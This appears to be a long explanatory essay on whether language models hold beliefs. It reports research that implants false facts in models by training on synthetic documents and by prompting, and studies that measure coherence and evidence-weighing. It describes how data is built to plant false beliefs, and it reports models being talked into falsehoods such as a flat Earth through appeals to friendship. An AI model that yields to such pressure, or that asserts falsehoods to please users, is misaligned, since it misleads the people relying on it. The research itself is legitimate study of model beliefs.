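| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
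| After the cutoff | 5 | The Assad government crushed an uprising in December 2024 |

One egregious false fact was that professional bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F (230°C), with frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. Most recipes call for an oven at about 350°F (175°C). Like each of the other facts, it came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true.

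The team tried three ways of putting a fact into Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. For prompting, they had another model, Claude, write twenty system prompts (standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation), making each as persuasive as it could, and kept the one that worked best for each fact. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which looks for the layer of the network that holds an association and changes the weights there, so that "the temperature for baking a cake" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. AlphaEdit changes one short association at a time, so the team had to cut each story into single-sentence claims.

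The third method was synthetic document training. A language model wrote 40,000 documents for each fact, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that treated the fact as true. The researchers then trained Llama further on these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model would not bring up the fact in unrelated conversations. Writing the documents for one fact cost about $80.

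To measure whether each model used its fact, the researchers gave it tasks that depended on the fact without asking about it. The cake model had to write code for a smart oven, create a web page with a sample recipe, answer a question about temperature safety in commercial bakery kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. Another model classified each answer as fitting the false story, fitting the truth, or ambiguous, and the researchers left out the ambiguous ones.

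Prompting and document training both passed this part of the test for most facts, but did less well with egregious facts in practical tasks such as writing code. Direct editing did badly throughout, often changing one consequence of a fact but not the others. Some of the trained facts also affected answers on distantly related topics. For example, models trained on the false law of gravity changed their estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

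In a further experiment, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different kinds there were. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as the others, but did much worse on tasks where the fact mattered only indirectly. This is close to Stich's distinction. Repeating a fact in one form was enough for the model to retrieve it, but combining the fact widely with the model's other information required training on documents that presented the fact in many settings.

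### Facts under challenge

The second measure was how firmly the model held to the false fact when challenged. In one version, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. In others, they asked it to find the errors in a passage that contained the false fact, or had Claude argue against the fact over four rounds of conversation.

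Under this pressure, prompted and trained models behaved very differently. In reality, 59 per cent of Kansas voters rejected the 2022 amendment. The model with the false result in its prompt normally answered that the amendment had passed. When told to answer according to what it actually believed, it answered that voters had rejected the amendment. When the researchers asked it to find the error in a passage, it identified the false result and gave the correct figure of 59 per cent. The trained model kept answering that the amendment had passed when given the same instructions. In the debate, it defended the result with details from the false story, such as high turnout in rural counties.

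The difference arises because a prompt adds text to what the model reads but leaves its weights alone, so whatever the model learned about Kansas in its original training is still there. The model goes along with the prompt when nobody challenges it, but an instruction to answer from its own beliefs gives it a reason to answer from its weights instead. Document training changes the weights, so the model still gives the implanted fact under the same instruction. When the researchers openly told a model to pretend that a false fact was true, it similarly did well on ordinary questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its answers. It also dropped many of the false facts when a wrong answer would have caused real harm, whereas trained models kept their subtle and pre-cutoff facts much more often.

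More time to think made little difference to trained models. The team implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and encouraged it to look for contradictions. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. In one example about cakes, it noted that 350°F is common advice, compared that with 450°F and chose 450°F.

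However, egregious facts stayed brittle even after document training. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Models also recognised other egregious facts as false when researchers showed them the true and false descriptions side by side and asked which was more likely. A fact's plausibility before training, measured by the probability the untrained model gave to the false answer, accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation in success between facts on most measures. Warnings at the top of each training document that its contents were false weakened egregious facts but had little or no effect on more plausible ones.

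Slocum and colleagues attribute this brittleness to conflict with basic knowledge about the world. The false law of gravity contradicts much of the training text, including accounts of planetary orbits and worked problems in mechanics, so a question that draws on this material can lead the model back to the true law in many ways. The false result in Kansas conflicts with very little besides some news reports. If this explanation is right, the brittleness of egregious false facts is some evidence that the model integrates new facts with what it already knows. In a database with no consistency check, existing entries would not affect a new one. However, a model that uses a law in one task and rejects it in another is less unified than believers are supposed to be. People can be inconsistent in this way too, as when a student can recite Newton's laws but still expects a heavy ball to fall faster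 than a light one.

The third measure used probes, simple classifiers that read a property such as truth from a network's internal activity, to compare implanted facts with true ones. Ordinary probes classified most of the prompted and trained facts as true. A stricter probe, built to separate implanted falsehoods from truths in a smaller Llama model, detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the trained after-cutoff facts and three of the five pre-cutoff ones. The researchers warn that a fact can look different inside the network without being disbelieved. Their synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on that difference.

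Slocum and colleagues conclude that document training "often (but not always)" implants genuine beliefs. The model they studied most is now old, but the method worked at least as well on larger models, including the largest they tried. However, training can have side effects on a model's other knowledge. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* reports that true and false statements became harder to separate inside a model after it had trained on false facts. By contrast, a person who picks up one wrong idea about baking does not usually become worse at telling true from false in general.

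### Treating the prompt as knowledge

Ana's allergy reaches her robot's language model through the prompt, and it contradicts nothing in the model's weights. Most of the false facts in the tests did contradict something there, so although the tests seem to suggest that the model will use the allergy but never hold it firmly, that conclusion needs care. If someone challenges the allergy, the model has no older answer to return to. But the weights don't support the allergy either, so the model's only evidence for it is the text in the prompt.

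That could matter if another text disagrees. Slocum and colleagues staged a web search that returned a detailed, authoritative account of the truth. Unlike argument, this substantially reduced false answers, even in trained models. But when the search returned the false account instead, the untrained model moved towards the falsehood to a similar extent for most kinds of fact. Readiness to give up a false belief is on Williams's list, but a model that accepts any official-looking page will give up true beliefs as well. If Ana's robot behaves the same way, a forged letter from an allergy clinic might change its advice as easily as a genuine one.

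A model can learn to treat the prompt more like its own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained one model on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts. Before each document, they put its fact in a marked slot in the prompt. They then filled the slot with a false fact that the model had not seen in training and asked questions that depended on it. Their belief rate is the share of answers that rely on the fact without mentioning the slot or the prompt, even in the reasoning before the answer.

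On simple questions about new facts, the original model, Qwen3-8B, had a belief rate of 0.09. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and to 0.86 after training on 10,000, an average gain of about 0.1 for each tenfold increase beyond the first hundred. One of the new facts was that the actor Tom Hanks had retired to run a pottery business in Maine. When asked about his upcoming films, the trained model answered that he had none. It also made up a name and a town for the pottery business.

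These beliefs were still weaker than those implanted by training a separate model on each fact. Models abandoned them more often when a user said twice that authoritative sources disagreed. After 4,000 training facts, the belief rate reached about 0.76 on test facts from the same generator as the training facts, but only about 0.6 on false claims from two public datasets.

A larger model, with 27 billion weights, acted on about 90 per cent of the new facts, but it acted on them without mentioning the prompt at most 20 per cent of the time. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that it was mostly following the slot. In Ana's case, though, naming the source should not count against belief. A nurse who says "it's on her chart" still believes that Ana is allergic, and has given a useful reason. The belief rate suits its original purpose of testing how a model behaves when it takes something false for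 granted, but it would be too low for a robot that openly relied on a medical file.

Sutradhar and Roger then tried to stop the model from mentioning the prompt by rewarding it for acting on the false fact without naming the slot as its source. This raised the belief rate further on several of their tests. They warn that these scores are harder to trust, because they had rewarded the model for something very close to what the tests measure. The model may have learned to avoid mentioning the prompt without treating the facts any differently.

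Partly for this reason, the researchers also checked the model's internal activity for words they had not trained it to suppress, such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared no more often for the false facts in the slot than for true ones. Even so, the researchers use "believes" only to mean that a model behaves as if it believes.

### How firmly a forecast is held

A believer should revise a belief when there is good evidence against it, and how much depends on the evidence they already have. Suppose Ana's file lists an allergy because she once had a rash as a child, while another patient's file lists the same allergy because a clinic confirmed it with several tests. The robot should give both patients the same warning today. But if each patient then has a new test that comes back negative, the robot should revise Ana's entry more readily than the other patient's.

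Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this using coin tosses, where the right amount of revision can be calculated exactly. An observer starts with no idea how biased a coin is, and treats every possible rate of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. After k heads in n tosses, the observer's probability that the next toss will be heads is

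p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Two observers can make the same forecast about a coin but hold different beliefs about it. Suppose one has seen one head in two tosses and the other has seen twenty heads in forty. The first puts the chance of heads at (1 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.5, and the second at (20 + 1) / (40 + 2), which is also 0.5. If the next toss is heads, the first observer's forecast rises to 3/5, or 0.6, while the second's rises only to 22/43, or about 0.51. If they instead see twelve heads in sixteen new tosses, their forecasts become 14/20, or 0.7, and 33/58, or about 0.57.

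The door robot's single probability was enough to determine how it would respond to every later camera reading. Revising a forecast about a coin after later tosses takes more information, because the forecast leaves out how probable each possible bias of the coin is.

Li and colleagues use "content" for the forecast a belief makes and "weight" for the number of new observations that forecast is worth. To measure weight, they varied the proportion of heads in the old evidence and in a batch of sixteen new tosses, and compared how strongly each affected the model's answer. If the old proportion has four times as much effect as the new one, the old evidence is worth 4 × 16 = 64 tosses. For the ideal observer, the weight always equals the number of tosses already seen. This holds whether the observer saw a record, which lists every toss in order, or a summary such as "32 heads and 32 tails",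 because the order gives no further information about the bias.

The researchers gave records and summaries of 64 tosses to nine openly available models, ranging from 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, and had them answer without reasoning first. Depending on the model and the wording of the question, the models weighted the record as if it contained 20 to 53 tosses and the summary as if it contained 9 to 151. The largest model came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The researchers also picked cases where a model gave almost the same forecast from a record as from a summary, and then showed it the same sixteen new tosses. In four of the six models tested this way, the forecast based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In a fifth, the forecast based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. The sixth model moved both forecasts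 by the right amount, but when the question was worded differently, it gave the summary five times the weight of the record.

Li and colleagues suggest that these models keep an answer without keeping a count of the evidence behind it. Each time a model is asked, it estimates the weight of the evidence again from the text it has been given, so the layout of the text and the wording of the question affect the result. An experiment without such text supports this. The researchers altered the internal activity of two small models to make them give the forecast that a different record would have produced. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12 per cent of the planted difference survived in one model and 24 per cent in the other, compared with just over 40 per cent when the models had read the records. A passage about a town library, as long as the list of new tosses, left the planted forecast in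 place, so the new evidence, rather than the added text, removed the forecast. In a larger model with a different design, however, the planted forecast lasted about as well as a natural one.

Writing the evidence down largely solved the problem. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses a weight of between 58 and 67 tosses, whether they had read a record or a summary. If a model miscounted, its answer matched the wrong count. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the record and the summary a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. Claude's reasoning cannot be switched off, so its result may depend on a count it has written out.

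Suppose Ana's robot logs whether she takes her evening tablet on time, and its software later condenses 64 entries into one line. The robot's forecast for tonight may stay the same, but a few missed tablets next week could change its later forecasts much more or much less than they would have with the full log. Li and colleagues found that the error can go in either direction, so an engineer can't correct it with a fixed adjustment. Having the robot work through the counts before answering would be safer.

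Weighing evidence poorly does not show that the models lack beliefs, since people do it too and still believe things. Li and colleagues cite the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who found in 1992 that people's confidence also depends more on how striking the evidence is than on how much of it there is. But a nurse usually keeps some sense of how sure she is from one conversation to the next, whereas the models seem to work out how sure they are afresh from whatever text is available.

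### Whether the comparison shows belief

Belief depth measures how closely an implanted fact resembles the rest of what a model knows. A sceptic can object that the model's other knowledge may not be belief either. The original model may have no belief that cakes bake at 350°F, only a tendency to produce text that fits that temperature. Training on documents that give a different temperature would then replace one tendency with another, and a high score would show only that the two are alike.

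The objection is strongest against the internal measure, which is only a comparison with known truths, and weaker against the other two. If a model writes 450°F into the code for an oven, or defends that figure through four rounds of argument, it is using the implanted fact in a new task, however its original 350°F should be described. Stich and Evans treated such wide use as a mark of belief in people, and a filing cabinet or a pill dispenser shows almost none of it. In the tests, the same model also gave up a fact it had read in a prompt but kept that fact after being trained on it. Calling the fact "stored data" in both cases doesn't explain the difference.

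The choice of tests is also disputed. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief*, which discusses an earlier set of measures, argues that putting a false fact in a prompt does not make a model believe it in the sense that matters. If a prompted model scores highly on a measure of belief, the measure must be faulty. The paper therefore favours open-ended questions over multiple choice, because prompted models did fairly well on multiple choice but worse when they had to answer freely.

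This is a reasonable way to discard bad tests, much as anyone would reject a test that credited a filing cabinet with beliefs. However, it assumes that prompted facts are not beliefs, so the surviving tests cannot be independent evidence for that assumption. The assumption is also doubtful for a fact such as Ana's allergy. A new nurse who knows about the allergy only from the chart would stop believing in it if the hospital told her the chart was wrong, but until then she believes what the chart says.

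How much the experiments prove therefore depends partly on the theory of belief. A dispositionalist who looks only at behaviour can count using a fact widely and keeping to it when challenged as part of believing it. Schwitzgebel also includes thoughts and feelings, which these tests did not measure. A representationalist can take the same results as evidence of a suitable inner state, but will want to identify that state. Someone who doubts that the word "cake" means anything to a language model can accept every result and still deny that the model believes anything about cakes.

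## Belief as a pattern in behaviour

People who use and repair machines often say that a machine thinks something, without first deciding what its signals mean to it. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defended this habit under certain conditions. He wrote that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine that it would give about a person, and useful when it helps somebody understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair it. Suppose Ana's robot telephones the pharmacy at ten to six. We can explain the call by saying that the robot believes the pharmacy closes at six, just as we might explain a nurse's call. If the pharmacy closes at seven, a technician can use the same explanation to work out what kind of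 error to look for.

McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time, because he thought the machines of his day had only a few each. For example, a program could have beliefs without having beliefs about its beliefs. He refused to answer the objection that a machine has no mental qualities unless it also does something else.

### A thermostat with three beliefs

An engineer who has a program's complete listing could, in principle, work out everything it will do without mentioning belief. McCarthy gave six reasons for mentioning it anyway. The listing does not show the program's current state, and the little an observer can find out about it may be easiest to express as beliefs and goals. Simulating the program may be a billion times too slow, or require facts about its surroundings that nobody has. Simulations also cover only the cases somebody runs, whereas beliefs can support general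 statements about the program's behaviour. Beliefs may be easier to understand than the listing. They may also be closer to what the designer had in mind, so a programmer can diagnose a fault as a false belief and then read only the code that produced it. Finally, the difference between two programs may be easiest to describe as a difference in beliefs.

His example is a shared computer that won't run one user's program. Perhaps the system believes that the user has just had a turn, or that he has used up his quota. A technician can often test such guesses without knowing much about how the system works inside.

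McCarthy wrote B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. Each version of B is like a table listing the sentences the machine believes in each of its states. The observer chooses the language of the sentences, and the machine need not contain them in any form. Anyone could draw up an absurd table, so McCarthy added criteria for judging a table as a whole. In a good table, the machine believes the obvious consequences of its beliefs, and its beliefs are as consistent as possible and change for sensible reasons, such as a new observation. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals, and it should believe what it asserts unless one of its goals involves lying. If two tables explain the behaviour equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better, so a stone should not be credited with any beliefs.

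If more than one table meets these criteria, the machine believes only the sentences on which all the reasonably good tables agree. McCarthy expected serious disagreement among them to be rare. He compared the problem to breaking a cipher, where people almost never find two different solutions unless the message is very short.

McCarthy's simplest case is a thermostat that turns the heat on when a room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it: that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. Its only goal is for the room to be all right. He ascribes no beliefs to it about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he included the example partly to provoke. But they describe thermostats in general better than any account of the parts does,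 because different models measure temperature in different ways.

The philosopher John Searle replied that a thermostat's states mean nothing to the thermostat, but McCarthy had not claimed that they did. McCarthy wrote that we need not say the device understands "too cold", because the words we use to state its belief belong to our language, not the thermostat's.

### The intentional stance and belief*

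McCarthy noted that all six of his reasons concern the limits of human knowledge. An observer with unlimited time and information might therefore not need to ascribe beliefs to a machine, which would make those beliefs look like merely a convenience for people who know less. Daniel Dennett's version of the idea avoids this problem.

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics and the state of the parts. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing works as its makers intended, and so expects an alarm set for eight to ring at eight. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett counts anything as a believer if the intentional stance reliably predicts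 a sufficient variety of its behaviour. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. They would foresee exactly how a stockbroker moves his fingers to place an order, but they would miss a pattern, namely that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Dennett held that this pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it to predict the stockbroker.

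Schwitzgebel calls theories of this kind superficialist. They hold that whether something has a belief depends entirely on facts near the surface, such as what it does and would do, and that hidden structure matters only because it produces those surface facts. On Dennett's view, a figure of solid balsa wood would have a certain belief if it could act and react in every situation exactly as a person with that belief does.

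His defence starts from why people care about one another's beliefs. Someone who wonders what a friend thinks of a garment wants to know whether she would wear it, how she would feel about getting it as a present, and what she would privately conclude about a person who wore it. Suppose a visitor from another planet matched the friend in all of this but had a very different brain. If we reserved the word "belief" for the friend, we would soon want another word for what the two have in common. We would end up using that word instead, because we rarely know how a new acquaintance's brain is arranged.

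These reasons include feelings and private thoughts, so Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience as part of the surface. Machine belief then depends on machine consciousness, and he expects no agreement about that for a long time. To let people discuss machines in the meantime, he introduces "belief*" for belief without any conscious aspect. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it gives that answer when asked and relies on it in other answers where it matters. The model must also usually draw the obvious conclusions from the claim, and rarely deny the claim or those conclusions. These tendencies must be fairly stable unless contrary evidence turns up.

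When Schwitzgebel tested this in March 2025, the models of the time seemed to believe* well-known facts but gave inconsistent answers about others. Asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron and then, at the end of the same reply, cobalt. Schwitzgebel recommends ascribing a belief* whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand. He expects people who live with robots to drop the asterisk, until doubts about whether the robots "really" believe seem like a philosopher's quibble.

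### One number behind sixteen answers

Researchers can measure "good enough". Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether an observer can work out a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers about a case and use it to predict the model's other answers about the same case.

The model read three kinds of text, each of which left a yes-or-no fact uncertain. The first was the profile of a patient from a US health survey, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second was the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret werewolves among them, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one. The third was the design of a social science experiment, and the unknown was which of two conditions had produced the higher average result.

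There were 500 cases of each kind, and each model gave 16 outputs for every case. Three were judgements of how likely the fact was, given as a number from 0 to 1, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges of probability. The other thirteen were decisions. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve were four decisions, each put in three ways. For example, the model might have to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10 per cent, or screen on the assumption that missing a sick patient was nine times as bad as screening a healthy one, or say whether to accept a bet that won nine points if the patient was ill and lost one point otherwise. Someone who wants the best average result should treat all three alike. If p is the probability of disease, the bet gains points on average when 9p is greater than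 1 − p, or when p is greater than 10 per cent.

Smolin and Wilder call the hidden degree of belief z, a number between 0 and 1. For a decision j with two options, where a = 1 means screening the patient or accepting the bet, they assume that

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, p / (1 − p). The model is equally likely to choose either option when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ, so this ratio gives its threshold for acting. The size of βⱼ shows how sharply its choices change around the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent and β is 2. A model whose belief is 5 per cent will then screen about 18 per cent of the time, and one whose belief is 20 per cent will screen about 84 per cent of the time. If β is 8, the model will almost never screen at 5 per cent and almost always screen at 20 per cent. The model's reported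 probabilities fix the scale, since the researchers assume that they scatter around z.

The formula is deliberately rigid, because a single number with unlimited decimal places could encode any set of sixteen answers if any rule for reading it were allowed. Here a higher z can only make the model more likely to act on the fact, and once z is known, one answer must not help predict another. More flexible curves, or two hidden numbers instead of one, predicted the answers no better.

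The researchers fitted the formula to some of the cases and tested it on others. In the test cases, they inferred z from the three judgements to predict the thirteen decisions, and then did the reverse. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions put 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5). They also explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

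In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted answers to a type of instruction, in a type of case, that they had not used for fitting. They replaced the separate α and β for each decision with one shared pair, and took the threshold τ from the wording of the instruction:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Predictions about the strongest models stayed accurate from one subject to another. An observer who learned how such a model bets on werewolves could then predict when it would recommend a kidney test.

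For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of a z inferred from all the other answers, but it was a much poorer predictor for weak models.

Weaker models also changed their thresholds when a decision was worded differently. Many needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent choice without one. These framing effects were mostly absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model shown, and its thresholds were close to those in its instructions. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have something like degrees of belief, because their answers still rise and fall together. However, they suggest that these models do not hold them as probabilities and then apply a rule to them.

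The researchers tested single decisions about yes-or-no facts, and they say a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. The beliefs might also work quite differently from human ones. A spreadsheet that calculated a risk of kidney disease from the same profile and compared it with each threshold would be more coherent than any of the models. High concordance therefore shows that a system's answers fit together, which is also true of McCarthy's thermostat. Unlike the spreadsheet, a single model can give coherent answers about patients, players and experiments, following instructions in ordinary English.

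### Answers that do not fit together

Other experiments found much less coherence. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models how likely various future events were, then told them to bet on the same events, in line with their beliefs, at a forecasting site's odds. All but one could bet on the right side of a fair coin toss, so most of them could follow the task. On real events, no model bet on the side favoured by its stated confidence in more than 79 per cent of cases, and the GPT models bet against their stated confidence more often than not.

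A model could reasonably treat the market's odds as evidence and move its estimate towards the market's price, but not past it. That would justify a smaller bet or none, but not a bet on the opposite side. When Pal and colleagues changed the payoff rule, each model mostly bet on the same sides as before, so its bets seem to have followed something steady that its stated confidence did not measure.

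Pal and colleagues also gave the models trivia questions and a search tool that always returned the right answer. The models used it somewhat more often when they were unsure, but for some of them the link between uncertainty and searching was close to zero. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly reports that models often stated a useful level of confidence but still answered questions they should have declined, even when wrong answers carried heavy penalties.

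The choice of models probably explains part of the disagreement with Smolin and Wilder. Pal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and several small open models, all older than GPT-5.6, and Smolin and Wilder also found weak models incoherent. The tasks matter too, because a bet against a market requires a model to compare its own estimate with somebody else's, whereas the odds in Smolin and Wilder's bets gave no information about the patient.

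How a model revises its beliefs is a separate test of coherence. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting a model to take new evidence into account, and measured how far each departed from Bayes' rule, the calculation the door robot used. Some came close, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb the model had learned. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities were wrong to begin with, so an exact calculation only carried the errors forward.

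Inconsistency among a model's probabilities is a reason to doubt that they accurately represent the world, but it is weaker evidence that the model has no beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can truly hold the beliefs it acts on even if they do not form a valid set of probabilities.

A believer's convictions should also survive pressure unrelated to the evidence. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for beliefs so central that giving one up would mean revising many others. People usually keep such a belief when they meet a clever argument against it, and assume the argument is flawed. The researchers tried to talk sixteen language models into five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5.

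They offered no evidence for these falsehoods. Instead, they appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model only repeats its training data and so knows nothing, used the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticised how it argued. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement, but not if it only admitted some uncertainty.

Every model eventually gave way. The eight models from October 2025 usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough. DeepSeek Reasoner agreed to put its training aside and declared that the Earth is flat. GPT-4o went on to explain that ships fade into the haze instead of sinking below the horizon. Several of the eight models from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the emotional appeals and pointed out the manipulation, but later gave way to arguments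 about whether they could know anything at all. No model did what the researchers expected a person to do, which is to admit that they can't answer the argument and keep the belief anyway.

The study does not show how often this happens, because a single failure in five attempts counted against a model. Sokol and colleagues also did not test people, and some people might say almost anything to end such a conversation. One abstract of *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* concludes that all current models fall short of human-level cognition, but the fuller paper concludes only that these five beliefs lacked the protection expected of core beliefs.

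McCarthy's criteria suggest another reading. A machine should count as believing what it asserts unless it has a goal that involves lying, and a model trained to please might well have such a goal. An observer could then say that the model steadily believes the Earth is round but strongly wants to agree with the user. To decide between the two readings, the observer would need to see what the model does next. If it then plans a flight from Sydney to Santiago by the short route across the far south, it is still relying on a round Earth. Sokol and colleagues accept that a model might only be accommodating the user, although they excluded answers in which the model openly said it was doing so.

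### Which entity would be the believer

The model began every attempt by rejecting the falsehood, even after it had given in during an earlier conversation. Its weights were the same throughout. So even if something stopped believing that the Earth is round, the model as a whole did not.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers credits the systems that people talk to with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which, like belief*, leave open whether the systems have genuine minds. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out the candidates for what has these quasi-beliefs. One is the model, meaning the weights and the way they fit together. Chalmers rejects it because a model is an abstract thing that does not change during a conversation, and because it behaves so differently across conversations that no single set of beliefs describes it. Another is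 the hardware, but a conversation may run on a server in New York for one reply and in Texas for the next, and a single chip handles many conversations at once.

The remaining candidate for the believer is the conversation itself. On the virtual instance view, the believer is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing takes place. Chalmers prefers to speak of a thread, which continues even if the company switches models partway through the conversation.

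Smolin and Wilder show how to measure this. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases of each kind, five separate times per case, without stating a probability. They then continued from each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 750 answers per model for each kind of case. The shared reasoning accounted for about half of the variation among answers to the same case, so the weights alone did not fix the belief.

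They also tried to predict a model's decisions from judgements it had made after a different piece of reasoning about the same case. These predictions were better than chance but generally less accurate than those based on judgements that followed the same reasoning. A model's beliefs therefore start out similar across conversations and diverge as the conversations go on. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly reports that probabilities collected in separate conversations often broke basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one. Within a single conversation, stronger models mostly followed these rules.

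Beckmann and Butlin argue that more than the text holds a conversation together. As a language model processes each word, it stores internal results that it uses for later words. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", researchers could detect a plan to end on "rabbit" before it had started the line. If another model took over halfway through, it would receive the words but not the plan, and it might finish the line differently. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that changes models contains two minds in succession, if it contains any, whereas Chalmers would count one.

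Beckmann and Butlin add a further candidate, the persona, a stable character that a model can adopt, such as the helpful assistant that companies train it to be. Long conversations can draw a model into a different persona that describes itself as conscious and has different values. In one such conversation with the model Qwen 3 32B, they kept the text the same and changed only the stored internal results from the model's own past replies, moving them slightly back towards the assistant. When asked ten times who it was, the unaltered version called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the altered version called itself a language model every time.

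If a mind is a persona, then a change of persona partway through a conversation replaces one believer with another. Alternatively, the same believer has changed its character, as people say of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. Gage kept his memories, and a new persona likewise has access to everything the old one stored in that conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think this supports treating the conversation as the believer, but they leave the question open.

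Which part of Ana's robot holds a belief depends on the belief. The fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin is in the language model's weights, so every conversation with that model starts with it. Ana's allergy is recorded only in her file, which would survive even if the manufacturer replaced the model overnight. McCarthy preferred to ascribe beliefs in whichever way explains the most behaviour with the fewest beliefs. By that standard, the whole robot, including the file, holds the belief about Ana's allergy, because one lasting belief then explains both Monday's warning and Tuesday's. If each conversation were the believer, explaining the warnings would require a new belief for each day.

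### A machine that looks everything up

The American philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that would show the right behaviour but, he argued, have no intelligence. Its programmers record in an enormous table every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party types whatever they like and the other always replies sensibly. Each time somebody types a remark, the machine finds a recorded conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the reply that comes next. If Ana tells it about her allergy and later asks about amoxicillin, it will warn her, because a sensible person would have done so.

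The machine only searches and copies. Block held that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, so two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation even though only one was intelligent. The same reasoning applies to belief. Under McCarthy's criteria, however, the machine would count as believing that Ana is allergic as soon as she mentions it, because that belief accounts for all of its later replies on the subject.

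An interpretationist can accept this. Anyone who thinks belief is a pattern in behaviour should not be surprised to find the pattern in odd materials, and the balsa wood figure was already such a case. Schwitzgebel takes a middle position. If the machine has no experiences, he holds, it has belief*, which is at best a borderline case of belief.

Critics can also deny that the machine behaves like a believer. Its table covers one hour, after which it has nothing to print, whereas a person can keep talking. It can learn only what someone types in, so it would keep recommending a pharmacy that had burned down that morning. Defenders of the example can answer by making the table longer and adding entries for everything a camera might see. Each addition makes the machine behave more like a person, but it also makes the table larger.

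Dennett replied that no such table could exist. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point in a conversation, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations of 1,000 words, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Anything that can converse sensibly on any topic must therefore work out its replies from a much smaller store of information. The smallest model in Smolin and Wilder's experiment has about four billion weights, too few to store an answer for every Werewolf game it might have to judge.

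Block's argument requires only that such a machine be possible in principle, so the size of the table does not refute him. But the size does limit what his example proves about machines that people can build. A language model could have memorised the answer to a common question, such as the capital of France, so a correct reply is little evidence of how the model produced it. Coherent answers about thousands of unfamiliar cases are good evidence that the model works something out, but they do not show what it works out or whether any part of the model stands for the fact in question.

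## Belief as a state inside the machine

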